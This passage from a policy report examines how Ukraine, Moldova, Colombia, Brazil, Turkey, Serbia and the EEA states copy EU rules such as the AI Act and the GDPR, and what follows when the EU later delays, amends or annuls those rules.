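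Moldova is ahead of Ukraine on data protection because it has already passed a law modelled on the GDPR. Ukraine's equivalent bill dates from October 2022, but parliament has approved it only at first reading.

Moldova may also have less time. Kachka said it was determined to meet the EU's interim conditions on the rule of law by the end of 2026, which would allow it to start closing other chapters. If Moldova joined within a few years, a complete national copy of the Act would soon become redundant, as it would in Montenegro. Krivokapić and Muftić nevertheless advise both countries to adopt the most urgent parts early, because waiting until accession would leave gaps in areas such as elections and disinformation.

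### What people go without in the meantime

If Ukraine's ministry had copied the Act in 2024 with its original dates, parliament would now have to amend the law during a war, when companies had only just begun to prepare for it. The sandbox experts may have to revise some of their advice, but they can do that without a parliamentary vote.

As a result, the public has had a long wait for enforceable rights. The ministry had already answered that objection in its white paper. It said that existing laws still apply to AI, including the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It argued that a law passed too early would protect nobody, because the state could not find and fine all the companies that broke it. The ministry admitted that guidelines were no substitute for binding rules, but said it had no better tool at the time.

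The point about enforcement is persuasive for the high-risk duties, which require inspectors who can judge complicated technical files. It is weaker for a simple rule that users must be told they are talking to a chatbot. Existing law is also a weak fallback. The Research Service warns that without better rules on personal data, even a new AI law could remain largely declaratory. It wants parliament to finish the data protection reform first, or at least at the same time. It adds that voluntary codes do not protect everyone equally or guarantee that anyone is held accountable for a violation.

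The ministry also proposed letting Ukrainian rights groups pass complaints directly to the large AI companies for priority treatment. Two groups, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, agreed to help. The white paper claimed that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Google could cover about 84 percent of possible human rights violations, but that figure was the four companies' combined share of the generative AI market. An unfair hiring program or a mistaken face match may not involve any of them, and a company that received a complaint could still refuse it.

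Meanwhile, the state is introducing AI much faster than it is regulating it. More than 350,000 people have used the assistant on the government's Diia portal since autumn 2025. In May 2026 the ministry added an AI agent to the Diia app, and about three million people used it in its first month to obtain official extracts and pay fines. Most of these uses may be harmless, but the ministry that promotes these services is also in charge of preparing the law that should restrain them.

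War strengthens some of the ministry's arguments. The ministry refuses to regulate military AI because Russia would not accept the same limits. But war also makes fake videos of politicians and commanders more dangerous. Moldova held its September 2025 parliamentary election during a Russian disinformation campaign. The AI Act would have helped only a little, since foreign agents do not label their forgeries. Rules for online platforms matter more here, and Ukraine does not expect its platform law until around January 2028.

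Some in the EU may see the long preparation as a way to delay an unpopular law. Ukrainian officials can answer that the EU set no start dates, that they are building the institution the EU asked for, and that Ukraine has adopted many EU rules in other digital fields. Kachka told the committee that digital policy is among Ukraine's best-rated areas in the Commission's reports. The EU has also postponed its own duties, which would weaken any complaint that Ukraine is late.

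That answer would be stronger if Ukraine had kept to its own schedule. Under the white paper, the first legislative step was a 2026 law covering about a fifth of the Act. That law could have contained the original prohibitions and the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. It would have needed little rewriting after July, because the EU left those parts almost unchanged. But the working group did not meet until June 2026, and the ministry was still discussing the drafting in September.

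## Colombia and Brazil: copying without an obligation

Neither Colombia nor Brazil has promised the EU an AI law, so both can copy as much or as little of the AI Act as they like. Legislators in both countries have drafted bills that sort AI systems by risk, much as the Act does, but neither country had passed one when the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026.

### Colombia's repeated attempts

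Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 is before the House of Representatives, and two similar bills have already failed. Bill 442 of 2025, inspired by the EU's Act, lapsed in mid-2025, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026). The science ministry then merged more than thirteen proposals into Bill 043 of 2025. President Gustavo Petro asked Congress in September 2025 to treat it as urgent, and the official gazette published a favourable committee report in December (Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025)). But Congress ran out of time, and the bill lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026.

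Petro's party, the Historic Pact, filed Bill 025 a month later, shortly before handing over power to President Abelardo de la Espriella. Adolfo Gómez of the law firm Garrigues says it largely repeats the articles of Bill 043, with some changes to the principles, such as free competition and the use of local knowledge. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) also quotes another lawyer, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, who expects the new government not to back the bill as it stands because such rules could harm the industry. The bill was still pending in early October, as was at least one rival bill in the Senate.

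Bill 043 follows the EU most clearly in its risk levels, which Revista Raya compares to a traffic light. The bill would have banned systems that manipulate people without their knowledge or score citizens on their behaviour. It would also have banned live facial recognition in public places, unless a judge allowed it in an urgent case such as a search for a missing person. Hiring software, systems that allocate state subsidies and tools that predict reoffending would have counted as high-risk. Most other systems would have had light duties, mainly to tell people they were dealing with AI. The ministry's own guide, Minciencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), instead describes the top level as "critical" systems that officials would review before use but not ban in advance. On that reading, the bill was softer than the AI Act on the most dangerous uses.

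Bill 025 applies to developers, providers and deployers. Its duties for riskier systems also resemble the EU's: impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, with penalties for breaches.

Colombia's proposal departs from the EU model in its choice of authority. The science ministry would be the national AI authority and could change the list of high-risk uses by administrative act, after a public consultation and with written reasons. The European Commission can change the EU's list too, but Parliament or the Council can block it. The Colombian ministry could also issue binding technical recommendations on how risky a system is, although other authorities would keep the final power to intervene. A decision by one minister could therefore give an employer in Bogotá new duties. The power to change the list would also let Colombia copy a change to the EU's list quickly, without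 a new law.

### A copy without the institutions

Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs rules for AI but calls its bill "regulatory mimicry". He argues that the EU's Act depends on a market of hundreds of millions of people and on national authorities with money and technical staff. Colombia can adopt the Act's principles but cannot import the institutions that enforce them. He finds it unclear who would carry out the bill's assessments and oversight, and with what resources.

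His second objection is about who controls the technology. A small Colombian company may use a foreign model without seeing its training data, design or safety test results. If the law requires that company to explain or audit the model, the company can't comply, while the foreign developer may feel little pressure. Arias Rivera also worries about the ministry's power over the high-risk list. Since a system's classification can decide which duties apply, he wants the law to include clear criteria and a way to challenge the ministry's decisions.

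The sponsors made most of their case for the earlier bills. When the government filed its first bill in May 2025, it said AI should serve humanity and that the law would make Colombia a regional leader (Ámbito Jurídico, *Para regular y desarrollar la tecnología en el país*, 2025). The EU was not the only model, since the bill also drew on OECD and UNESCO standards and on work in Brazil, Argentina and Chile, according to Análisis Urbano. Minciencias, the science ministry, presented Bill 043 as a way to help people adopt AI and to strengthen the country's scientific and technological capacity. In a leaflet, MinTIC, the technology ministry, promised training for workers, supervised testing schemes, compensation for victims and a "living law" that Minciencias would update regularly.

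The sponsors would answer Arias Rivera that the law itself would build the missing capacity. That is possible, since few countries train AI inspectors before they have an AI law. But the plans for Bill 043 included a national council of unpaid experts, which is a weak basis for supervising police software or bank lending. El Cronista also reported that experts thought the bill's effect would depend on the state's capacity.

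Arias Rivera is too generous to the EU, which postponed its high-risk rules because its authorities and standards were not ready. The delay strengthens his warning to Colombia, because even wealthy countries that share the work have struggled to prepare.

Copying the EU more closely might help Colombia with foreign models. The AI Act puts most of the paperwork on the provider, so a company that sells hiring software in Europe will have to prepare a technical file, and a Colombian buyer could ask for a copy. But because the EU postponed this requirement, many providers will have no legal reason to finish those files before December 2027. If Colombia's duties started earlier, its companies might have to ask for documents that don't exist yet.

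Some harms are already visible. The journalist Camilo Andrés García investigated a Facebook page that had posted 1,146 videos of AI-generated people since September 2025 and drawn 384.5 million views. The fifty videos that mentioned De la Espriella all favoured his government. García did not identify who ran the page or link it to the president's campaign. Some commenters took the videos for real even though Facebook had labelled them as AI content, so a labelling duty copied from the EU would have made little difference. García told Revista Raya that much of the debate in Colombia overlooks how people there already use AI.

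### Brazil changed its text before the EU did

Brazil got further. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the party groups (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

Vilela describes four risk levels in the Senate's text: excessive, high, medium and low. The text bans systems of excessive risk, including crime-prediction systems and weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The weapons ban goes beyond the AI Act, which excludes military uses. Brazil's senators used the EU's method of sorting systems by risk but did not limit themselves to the EU's list of bans.

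They also weakened the bill during the negotiations, according to its supporters. In late November 2024 an opinion article in Brasil de Fato accused President Lula's government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global model, and of bargaining rules away at home while Lula called for AI governance at the G20. This was a year before the European Commission proposed changing its own Act, so the EU's delay cannot explain the weakening.

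The Chamber's special committee then held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). These hearings also ended before the Commission published its proposal, so the AI Act's dates still seemed firm to anyone who cited the law there.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Motta did not give the EU's postponement as a reason. By mid-July the Chamber had moved the vote to after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). There was no sign of a vote by early December.

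Brazil has some rules in the meantime. Startupi notes that companies already had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

### Companies that follow EU rules anyway

EU law can also reach customers in other countries without any parliament copying it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that many companies cannot afford to give up the EU market, and that applying the EU's rules everywhere is often cheaper than making a separate product for Europe.

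Bradford also explained why governments might copy EU law afterwards. Exporters that already follow strict EU rules want their rivals at home to bear the same costs, so they lobby for a similar law. In Colombia, the technology industry's trade association instead lobbied against Bill 043. Before the bill lapsed, the association asked Congress to archive it, arguing that 91.8 percent of the country's companies were small or medium-sized and only 2.4 percent of those used AI (Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*). Companies that don't sell AI in Europe and use little of it at home have little to gain from an EU-style law.

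Some recent evidence suggests that companies outside the Act's reach pay attention to it. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports research on companies that cite the Act when they disclose how they govern AI. Nearly half of them have no legal obligation to follow it.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. It covers only companies that cite the Act, so it doesn't show how many others ignore it. A company can also cite a law to reassure investors without changing its products. The article appeared on 30 July, three days after the amendments took effect, so the research can hardly show how companies responded to them.

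The amendments could still affect people in Colombia and Brazil through these companies. Suppose a maker of hiring software had planned to apply the EU's high-risk duties worldwide from August 2026. It can now wait until December 2027, and this delay, which nobody in Brazil voted for, would also postpone the protections for job applicants in São Paulo.

The rules that the EU kept or added may spread more easily. A developer that builds invisible marks into its image generator to meet the EU's transparency rules may find it simplest to leave them on everywhere. It may do the same with safeguards against sexual images made without consent. A notice that a chatbot is a machine is easier to switch off outside Europe, so Colombians may need their own law to be sure of seeing one. They also need a law to cover AI that local companies build and sell only in Colombia, and systems that Colombian public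 bodies develop.

### What a voluntary copier loses

Colombia could ignore an EU amendment without legal consequence. It could keep the 2024 list of bans or add the new ban, and it could start its high-risk duties before or after the EU. It could also drop a rule that didn't work without EU approval.

But a country that copies the Act without an obligation also gets little from the EU for keeping up. Colombia and Brazil would get none of the rewards open to Norway, Serbia or Ukraine, such as equal market access, Growth Plan money or a place at European AI Board meetings. Their officials can read the Commission's guidelines and, unlike Serbians and Ukrainians, get official versions of EU laws in their own languages. Nobody in Brussels has a duty to explain how those guidelines fit a Colombian law, though.

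The political loss may matter more. In 2024, a bill's sponsors could tell hesitant colleagues that they were following a model the EU had settled. Opponents can now reply that the EU itself decided that its companies and authorities weren't ready. This argument is fair for the high-risk duties but not for the prohibitions or the transparency rules, which the EU largely kept. Lozano, writing in October, mentioned the postponement but still presented the EU as the most advanced example and Colombia's lack of a law as a problem. He was more troubled that none of Colombia's new bills dealt with people who lose their jobs to AI.

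### Has the EU's delay weakened bills elsewhere?

If legislators in Colombia and Brazil had dropped or softened their bills because the EU changed course, the setbacks should have come after November 2025, and someone should have cited the EU as a reason.

| Date | What happened | Reason on record | EU position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Brazil's Senate passes a text that critics call weakened | Deal between party groups | 2024 timetable stands |
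| Mid-2025 | Colombia's Bill 442 lapses | Time ran out | 2024 timetable stands |
| December 2025 | Colombia's gazette publishes a favourable report on Bill 043 | Sponsors claim growing consensus | Delay proposed |
| June 2026 | Bill 043 lapses | Time ran out | Delay agreed |
| June and July 2026 | Brazil's Chamber postpones its vote | Unfinished report, talks with the Senate | Delay agreed, then published |
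| July 2026 | Historic Pact files Bill 025 | Party wants a law before leaving office | Amendments take effect |

Some setbacks came after the EU's proposal, but no one is on record blaming the EU for them. Bill 043 lapsed six weeks after the EU agreed its delay, but this timing is weak evidence of a link, because Bill 442 had lapsed in the same way a year earlier, before the delay was agreed. The industry's argument was about the number of small companies in Colombia. In Brazil, an unfinished report and an approaching election are enough to explain the postponed vote.

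Bill 025 is evidence against a strong effect. Its sponsors filed a text much like the old one more than two months after the EU had agreed to postpone its own rules. But they were about to go into opposition and were unlikely to have to implement the law.

Brazil's deputies are also still advancing other technology regulation. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. It includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026) reports that the full Chamber passed a bill on 3 December to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. That bill is about competition, so its passage is weak evidence of how deputies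 view Bill 2338. The consumer bill is more relevant, but so far only a committee has approved it.

The EU's delay may still have had an influence that public statements would not reveal. A deputy who knows that Europe's high-risk duties won't start until the end of 2027 has less reason to hurry, and lobbyists can cite the delay in private meetings.

Ribeiro's report will be a better test of whether the EU's delay is spreading. He argued in Lisbon in June for a "living law" on AI (PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026)), a phrase Colombia's technology ministry had already used. If he proposes later start dates or lighter high-risk duties than the Senate did, and cites the EU's amendments as the reason, Brazil will be a documented case of that spread.

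## Data protection laws modelled on EU rules that then changed

Other countries have been copying the EU's data protection law for much longer than its AI law. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995. In April 2016 it adopted the GDPR, which replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. The general Digital Omnibus would now change the GDPR. Some of the copies are therefore old enough to show the drawbacks of following an EU law that changes.

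| Country | EU law it followed | Copy took effect | Time behind the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1995 Directive | 7 April 2016 | Moved partly towards the GDPR on 1 June 2024, six years after the GDPR began to apply |
| Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | GDPR | 20 July 2018 | Eight weeks |
| Serbia | GDPR | 21 August 2019 | About 15 months |
| Moldova | GDPR | 23 August 2026 | More than eight years |

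### Turkey: a new law on an old model

Turkey's parliament passed the country's first general data protection law, Law 6698, on 24 March 2016. Legislators had modelled it on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The law entered into force on 7 April, and twenty days later the EU adopted the GDPR, which would replace the Directive.

Turkish lawmakers could have foreseen the change, because the European Parliament and the Council had agreed on the GDPR's text in December 2015. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls Turkey's use of the older model a strategic choice, meant to build a culture of data protection with less complex rules. Turkey was also in a hurry, because a data protection law was one of the EU's conditions for letting Turkish citizens travel without visas. In May 2016 the Commission reported that Turkey still had to bring its rules up to EU standards. Ten years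 later Turkish citizens still need visas, though Turkey has missed other conditions too.

Parts of the law were out of date from the start. The GDPR lets people take their data from one company to another, makes many organisations appoint a data protection officer, and requires an assessment before risky uses of data. Law 6698 did none of this. It also made companies enter their data processing in a public register, a duty the GDPR dropped. The law required companies to report data breaches "as soon as possible", and in 2019 the Turkish regulator closed this gap without waiting for parliament by interpreting the phrase as 72 hours, the GDPR's deadline.

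Sending data abroad caused the most trouble. A company could send data to any country on the regulator's list of safe destinations, but the regulator never published a list. The company could also ask the regulator to approve a written undertaking, but the regulator approved only a handful. Otherwise, it needed each person's explicit consent. An Istanbul shop that kept its customers' emails on a foreign server, for example, needed consent from every customer, and any customer could withdraw it. DataGuidance, a legal information service, concludes that lawful transfers were nearly impossible.

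Parliament repaired some of this in 2024. Lawmakers submitted the amendments on 16 February and the official gazette published them on 12 March, according to CMS's *Data protection reform in Türkiye*. The amendments changed three articles from 1 June:

- Article 9 now lets companies send data abroad under a standard contract, much as the GDPR does.
- Article 6 gives more grounds for using sensitive data without consent, for example when an employer needs health data to meet its duties on workplace safety.
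- Article 18 sends appeals against fines to administrative courts instead of criminal judges, and adds a fine for failing to report a standard contract.

Turkey's amended law still differs from the GDPR. Koksal's *Law (No. 6698)* explains that a Turkish company must notify the regulator within five business days of signing a standard contract, while an EU company has no such duty. Consent now justifies a transfer only in occasional cases. *Turkish data protection law* describes the amendments as a first step towards the GDPR and finds that significant differences remain. Parliament did not add data protection officers or the right to move data.

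The years of waiting for the amendments were a greater burden than passing them, which took less than four weeks. In those years, companies collected consents that they could no longer rely on for regular transfers once the law changed. They had until 1 September 2024 to switch to the new system, but the regulator published the detailed rules on transfers only on 10 July. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that companies struggled with the short deadline. The old system also did little for customers, who had no real choice when a company could not run its email without their consent.

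Turkey had no deadline for catching up with the GDPR. Its accession talks had stalled, and the EU had not made funding conditional on changes to three articles of its data protection law. IAPP dates the government's shift towards the GDPR to policy documents published after 2020, by which time the GDPR had applied for two years.

### Why the EEA states needed only eight weeks

Non-members can adopt a complicated EU law quickly when they are ready for it, as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein did with the GDPR. The EEA Joint Committee added it to the EEA Agreement on 6 July 2018. *Norway*, by the law firm network L&E Global, says that only Liechtenstein had made a constitutional reservation, which it lifted on 19 July. The decision took effect the next day. Norway's government had already arranged for the country's new Personal Data Act to take effect on the same day as the decision, whatever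 the date.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway already followed the 1995 Directive under the EEA Agreement, so their regulators and companies knew the main ideas. They also had two years to prepare between the GDPR's adoption and the date it began to apply. They had good reason to hurry, because if the old rules had stayed in the agreement for long, EU companies might have had to follow the GDPR's rules on transfers to non-EEA countries when sending personal data to Norway.

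Institutional questions were easier to settle for the GDPR than they are for the AI Act. National regulators enforce the GDPR against companies, so nobody had to decide whether the Commission could fine a Norwegian firm. The harder question was how the three states would take part in the European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together and can settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The EU and the three states agreed that their regulators would have the same rights and duties on the Board as the others, except that they could not vote or stand for election as chair or deputy chair. The Board records their positions separately.

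The three regulators are therefore bound by decisions they cannot vote on, but they can still influence them. In July 2023 Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising without a valid legal basis. It then asked the Board to act, and in October the Board told the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in Europe, to impose a ban across the EEA.

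The agreement also covers Commission decisions that data can flow freely to a country outside the EEA. Unless they object beforehand, the three states apply such a decision at the same time as EU members, without waiting for the Joint Committee. This does not extend to amendments to the GDPR itself, so the general Digital Omnibus would have to go through the full procedure.

The eight-week gap did very little harm in the three states. People there received the GDPR's new rights slightly late, and companies had to follow the old national law at home in the meantime. Greater harm may come if the EU loosens the GDPR, because a Norwegian government that preferred the stricter version would have little chance of keeping it.

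### Serbia's near-literal copy

Serbia's parliament passed its version of the GDPR on 9 November 2018, after more than five years of preparation. In CorD Magazine's *Accessing Digital Markets*, Danilo Krivokapić, director of the Belgrade digital rights group SHARE Foundation, calls the law an almost word-for-word copy of the GDPR.

Critics, including Serbia's own regulator, the Commissioner, said Serbia's data protection law was a poor transcription of the GDPR. The Commissioner said the drafters had not fitted the GDPR into the rest of Serbian law, according to the law firm Karanovic & Partners. The drafters also left out all 173 recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the GDPR's articles, so Serbian judges have the same provisions without the text that EU judges and lawyers use to interpret the short or vague ones.

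The European Commission had noticed the missing recitals in the draft. According to BDK Advokati's *EC's qualified support to Serbia's draft data protection law*, the Commission said the omission did not necessarily make the law deficient, but advised the government to check whether the text needed some of the recitals' clarifications.

Another Serbian lawyer, Zunic Maric, took a much harsher view of the EU's response, writing in *Ministry of Justice Got Lost in Translation* that Serbia would have to replace its entire data protection framework on its first day in the EU, so five years of work had been in vain. This goes too far, because the GDPR would apply directly from that day and replace even a perfect copy. The work is still worth something if officials and companies learn rules that they will later have to follow.

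The drafters' departures from the GDPR may have done more harm than their copying. Internet Policy Review's *Will Serbia adjust its data protection framework to GDPR in practice?*, written by a member of SHARE Foundation in 2019, gives several examples. The drafters mixed in provisions from a separate EU directive on police data, which made the text hard to follow even for lawyers. They included nothing on video surveillance. The GDPR lets governments restrict people's rights only through legislation, but the Serbian article on restrictions omits this condition, so a ministry or a company could claim the power to restrict someone's rights on its own authority.

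Companies and public bodies in Serbia had nine months to prepare, compared with two years in the EU. For much of that time the country had no Commissioner, because the previous one's term ended in December 2018 and parliament did not choose a successor until the following summer. The penalties are also weak. The highest fine for a company is 2 million dinars, as in the draft AI law, while under the GDPR it is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

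Still, people did use the law. SHARE Foundation wrote to Google that Article 44, which mirrors Article 27 of the GDPR, required it to appoint a representative in Serbia (SHARE Foundation's *Law on Data Protection in Serbia New legal obligation for Google*). Google appointed one in 2020. The Commissioner also used the law to question Belgrade's new facial recognition cameras, which the Chinese company Huawei had supplied. In November 2019 the Commissioner found that the police had not properly assessed the cameras' effect on privacy. The law took the duty to make such an assessment directly from the GDPR.

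These are modest results, but they would have been harder to achieve under Serbia's 2008 law. They also depended on an active pressure group and a regulator willing to contradict the police.

Serbia's justice ministry is revising the country's data protection law, which was modelled on EU rules and has applied for only seven years. The EU is still negotiating changes to those rules in the Digital Omnibus, so parliament could pass a revised law that soon differs from EU rules again.

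### Moldova and the next version of the GDPR

Moldova has copied both of the EU's general data protection laws. Its 2011 act followed the 1995 Directive, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Moldova* explains. Six months later, the Commission proposed the GDPR to replace that Directive. Moldova's parliament passed a new law based on the GDPR in July 2024. The law took effect on 23 August 2026, nine months after the Commission proposed changing the GDPR.

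Moldova's copy of the GDPR is better than Serbia's in several ways. Companies had two years to prepare. A separate law covers police data, according to Moldpres' *New rules on personal data protection enter into force in Moldova* (2026). The Parliament of Moldova's *Lege Nr. LP195/2024 privind protecția datelor cu caracter personal* (2024) keeps most of the GDPR's article numbers, which makes the two laws easy to compare. Parliament also adapted the law to local needs by exempting companies based in the EEA from the rule that foreign companies normally need a representative in Moldova.

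Moldova also has a substitute for the missing recitals. The national data protection centre (CNPDCP) has rewritten them as guidance in *Îndrumări/explicații în vederea aplicării corecte a Legii nr. 195/2024* (2026). One paragraph still refers to "this regulation", although the Moldovan act is a law. The centre can easily correct this small slip because it has reserved the right to adjust the guidance over time.

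Companies were also still waiting for detailed rules with less than eight months to go, according to *Carolina Bugaian, EBA President, Moldcell CEO participated*, an account by the business association EBA Moldova of a speech by its president. The law partly makes up for this by phasing in the fines. The maximum is 2 million lei (about €100,000) or, for a company, 2 percent of turnover if that is more. Offenders pay only 10 percent of their fine in the law's first year and 40 percent in the second.

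Several articles would differ from the GDPR if the EU adopted the Commission's proposal. The Council would change less.

| Article | Moldova's law | Commission's proposal | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: personal data | Any information about a person who can be identified | Information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Keep the present definition and add rules on pseudonymisation |
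| 6: grounds for using data | "Legitimate interests", with no mention of AI | Confirm that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest | Clarify the point, with safeguards |
| 9: sensitive data | Ten exceptions to the ban, none for AI | Add exceptions for stray sensitive data in AI and for some biometric identity checks | Allow both, with safeguards |
| 22: automated decisions | Right not to be subject to them, with three exceptions | Rewrite the right as a list of permitted decisions | Early draft dropped the change |
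| 33: data breaches | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Report only breaches with a high risk, within 96 hours, through one EU portal | National portals instead of an EU one |

Article 4 would matter most because it determines when the rest of the law applies. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities treated the Commission's definition as unacceptable, according to the legal news service Lexgo, and most governments also opposed it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by May the Council's draft had removed three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR. If the governments prevail, Moldova can leave its Article 4 unchanged.

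Article 9 is more likely to diverge, because both the Commission and the Council want an exception for AI. Developers often train models on text from the internet, which may mention a person's illness or religion even if the developer has no use for these details. Under the Council presidency's text of 21 May, a developer that had tried to keep this data out could rely on the exception. It would have to erase any such data it found or, if that meant rebuilding the model, make sure the data never appeared in the model's output. The exception would not cover sensitive details that users type into a chatbot.

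A developer in Chișinău would have no such exception, and would compete with Romanian developers who work in the same language and could train on much the same websites. Moldova could copy the exception, but Law 195 is an organic law, so changing it requires a majority of all elected members of parliament. The Moldovan rule would be safer for people whose medical history is online, at least if the centre enforced it.

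The Moldovan and EU rules may already differ even where their wording is the same. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. For example, a hospital might send a research company patient records with the names replaced by codes, and keep the key. The records would still be personal data for the hospital, but they may not be for the company if it has no reasonable way to identify the patients.

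The Moldovan centre's guidance, dated five months after the judgment, repeats the GDPR's older explanation that coded data is information about an identifiable person if someone could link it to that person with additional information. It does not explain that whether the person is identifiable may depend on who holds the data. A Moldovan research company that followed the guidance would probably apply the whole law to records that a company in Bucharest could treat as anonymous. The centre could correct the guidance without parliament, but it has to follow the EU court's judgments to know that a change is needed.

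### What an adequacy decision requires

Moldova's centre says it wants to match EU standards so that the Commission will recognise that Moldova protects personal data adequately. This recognition, called an adequacy decision, would let EU companies send personal data to Moldova almost as freely as to another member state.

Without an EU adequacy decision for Serbia, companies need other safeguards to send personal data there. A German company that hires a Belgrade firm to run its payroll would usually sign standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. It would also have to check whether Serbian law, including the law on state surveillance, could stop the Belgrade firm from complying with them. A small company that can't afford lawyers for this may hire a firm in Zagreb instead, because Croatia is in the EU.

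Under the GDPR, the Commission must consider the country's data protection statute as well as the rule of law, the security services' access to data, the independence of the regulator, whether people can obtain redress, and the country's international commitments. It must review each adequacy decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

The legal test comes from a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. He complained that Facebook was sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Commission had decided in 2000 that data was safe with American companies that joined a scheme called Safe Harbour. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck that decision down. It held that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the country may use different means if they are effective in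 practice.

A country does not have to copy the GDPR's wording to get an adequacy decision from the Commission. In January 2024 the Commission confirmed eleven older decisions, including those for Israel, Canada and New Zealand, whose laws are not copies of the GDPR. Japan obtained its decision in 2019 partly by adding special rules for data from the EU. Britain started with the GDPR's text and loosened it in 2025, and the Commission still renewed Britain's decisions that December.

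Copying the wording is not enough either. Serbia has one of the closest copies outside the EEA but no adequacy decision. Faults in its law may help explain why. A ministry can restrict people's rights without legislation, which leaves them less well protected than people in Austria, even if most of the articles match. The maximum fine of €17,000 will not deter a large company. Moldova has higher fines, but its centre will need time to show that it can impose them and that courts will uphold its decisions.

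Aligning with EU law still makes the Commission's assessment easier, since officials can compare the two laws article by article, and it saves work for companies that operate in both places. But a ministry that wants free data flows would do better to spend its effort on an independent regulator and limits on surveillance than on matching the EU's wording exactly.

The EU can grant an adequacy decision to a country that protects personal data well, which allows data to be transferred there from the EU without extra safeguards. The AI Act has no equivalent benefit for countries that copy it.

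### Can a country stay stricter than the EU?

If the EU loosens the GDPR, a country that keeps the old text should not lose its chance of an adequacy decision. Essential equivalence is a minimum standard, so the Commission has no reason to refuse a country because its law requires more data breaches to be reported or protects sensitive data better than EU law does.

Companies operating in both the EU and Moldova would have to deal with different rules. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank with branches in Romania and Moldova would have 96 hours to report a serious breach in Romania but 72 in Moldova. It would have to report less serious breaches only in Moldova. Most banks could manage this by following the stricter rule everywhere. The sensitive data rule would be harder for AI developers, because they might have to train a separate model for Moldova or stay out of its market.

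Stricter rules could also complicate data flows from Moldova to the EU. Moldova's data protection centre can decide which foreign countries protect data adequately. If the EU greatly weakened the GDPR, a Moldovan privacy group could ask whether the EU still qualified. A government that wants to join the EU would hardly welcome that question, but the Council's position makes it unlikely to come up.

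Copying a looser rule has risks as well. The EU's Court of Justice can strike down an amendment that violates fundamental rights. A country that had copied the amendment would then have to change its law a second time, while one that had done nothing would already comply. Serbia, Moldova and Turkey also belong to the Council of Europe's data protection convention (Convention 108), which defines personal data broadly, so they could not narrow their own definitions just because the EU had done so.

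How long a country can stay stricter than the EU depends on its relationship with the EU. Turkey can do so while its accession talks are frozen. Serbia and Moldova can do so until they join, though the Commission may count the differences against them in its yearly reports.

Moldova therefore has little reason to amend Law 195 as soon as the Digital Omnibus passes. If it joins the EU within a few years, the amended GDPR will apply there anyway. Until then, its data protection centre can update the guidance, and companies that have just adapted to one new law would not have to adapt to another.

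## EU rules struck down or cut back after others adopted them

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it went further with two other laws. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on storing phone and internet records because it violated people's rights. In 2026 the EU exempted most companies from a directive on sustainability reporting, mainly to save them money. Norway had already written both directives into its own law, and Serbia had copied the one on phone and internet records.

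### Storing everyone's phone records

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, 2006/24/EC, in March 2006. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said. Police could use the records to investigate serious crimes. The Court of Justice declared the directive invalid on 8 April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Court found this mass storage of personal data disproportionate.

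Striking down the directive did not remove the copies of it, even inside the EU, because each member state had its own storage law, which somebody still had to repeal or challenge in court. Graver and Harborg (2015), in *Datalagring og menneskerettighetene*, list eleven countries, from Germany to Cyprus, whose courts had struck down the national version, some of them years before the EU's own court acted. According to IT-Pol's *The new Danish data retention law*, Denmark kept its version until 30 March 2022. Šedová (2026), in *Supreme Court*, reports that the Czech state must apologise to a claimant because its blanket storage rules seriously violated EU law.

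People in these countries could invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter does not bind Norway or Serbia, so people there had to rely on their own constitutions or the European Convention on Human Rights, which both countries have joined.

### The Norwegian law that never took effect

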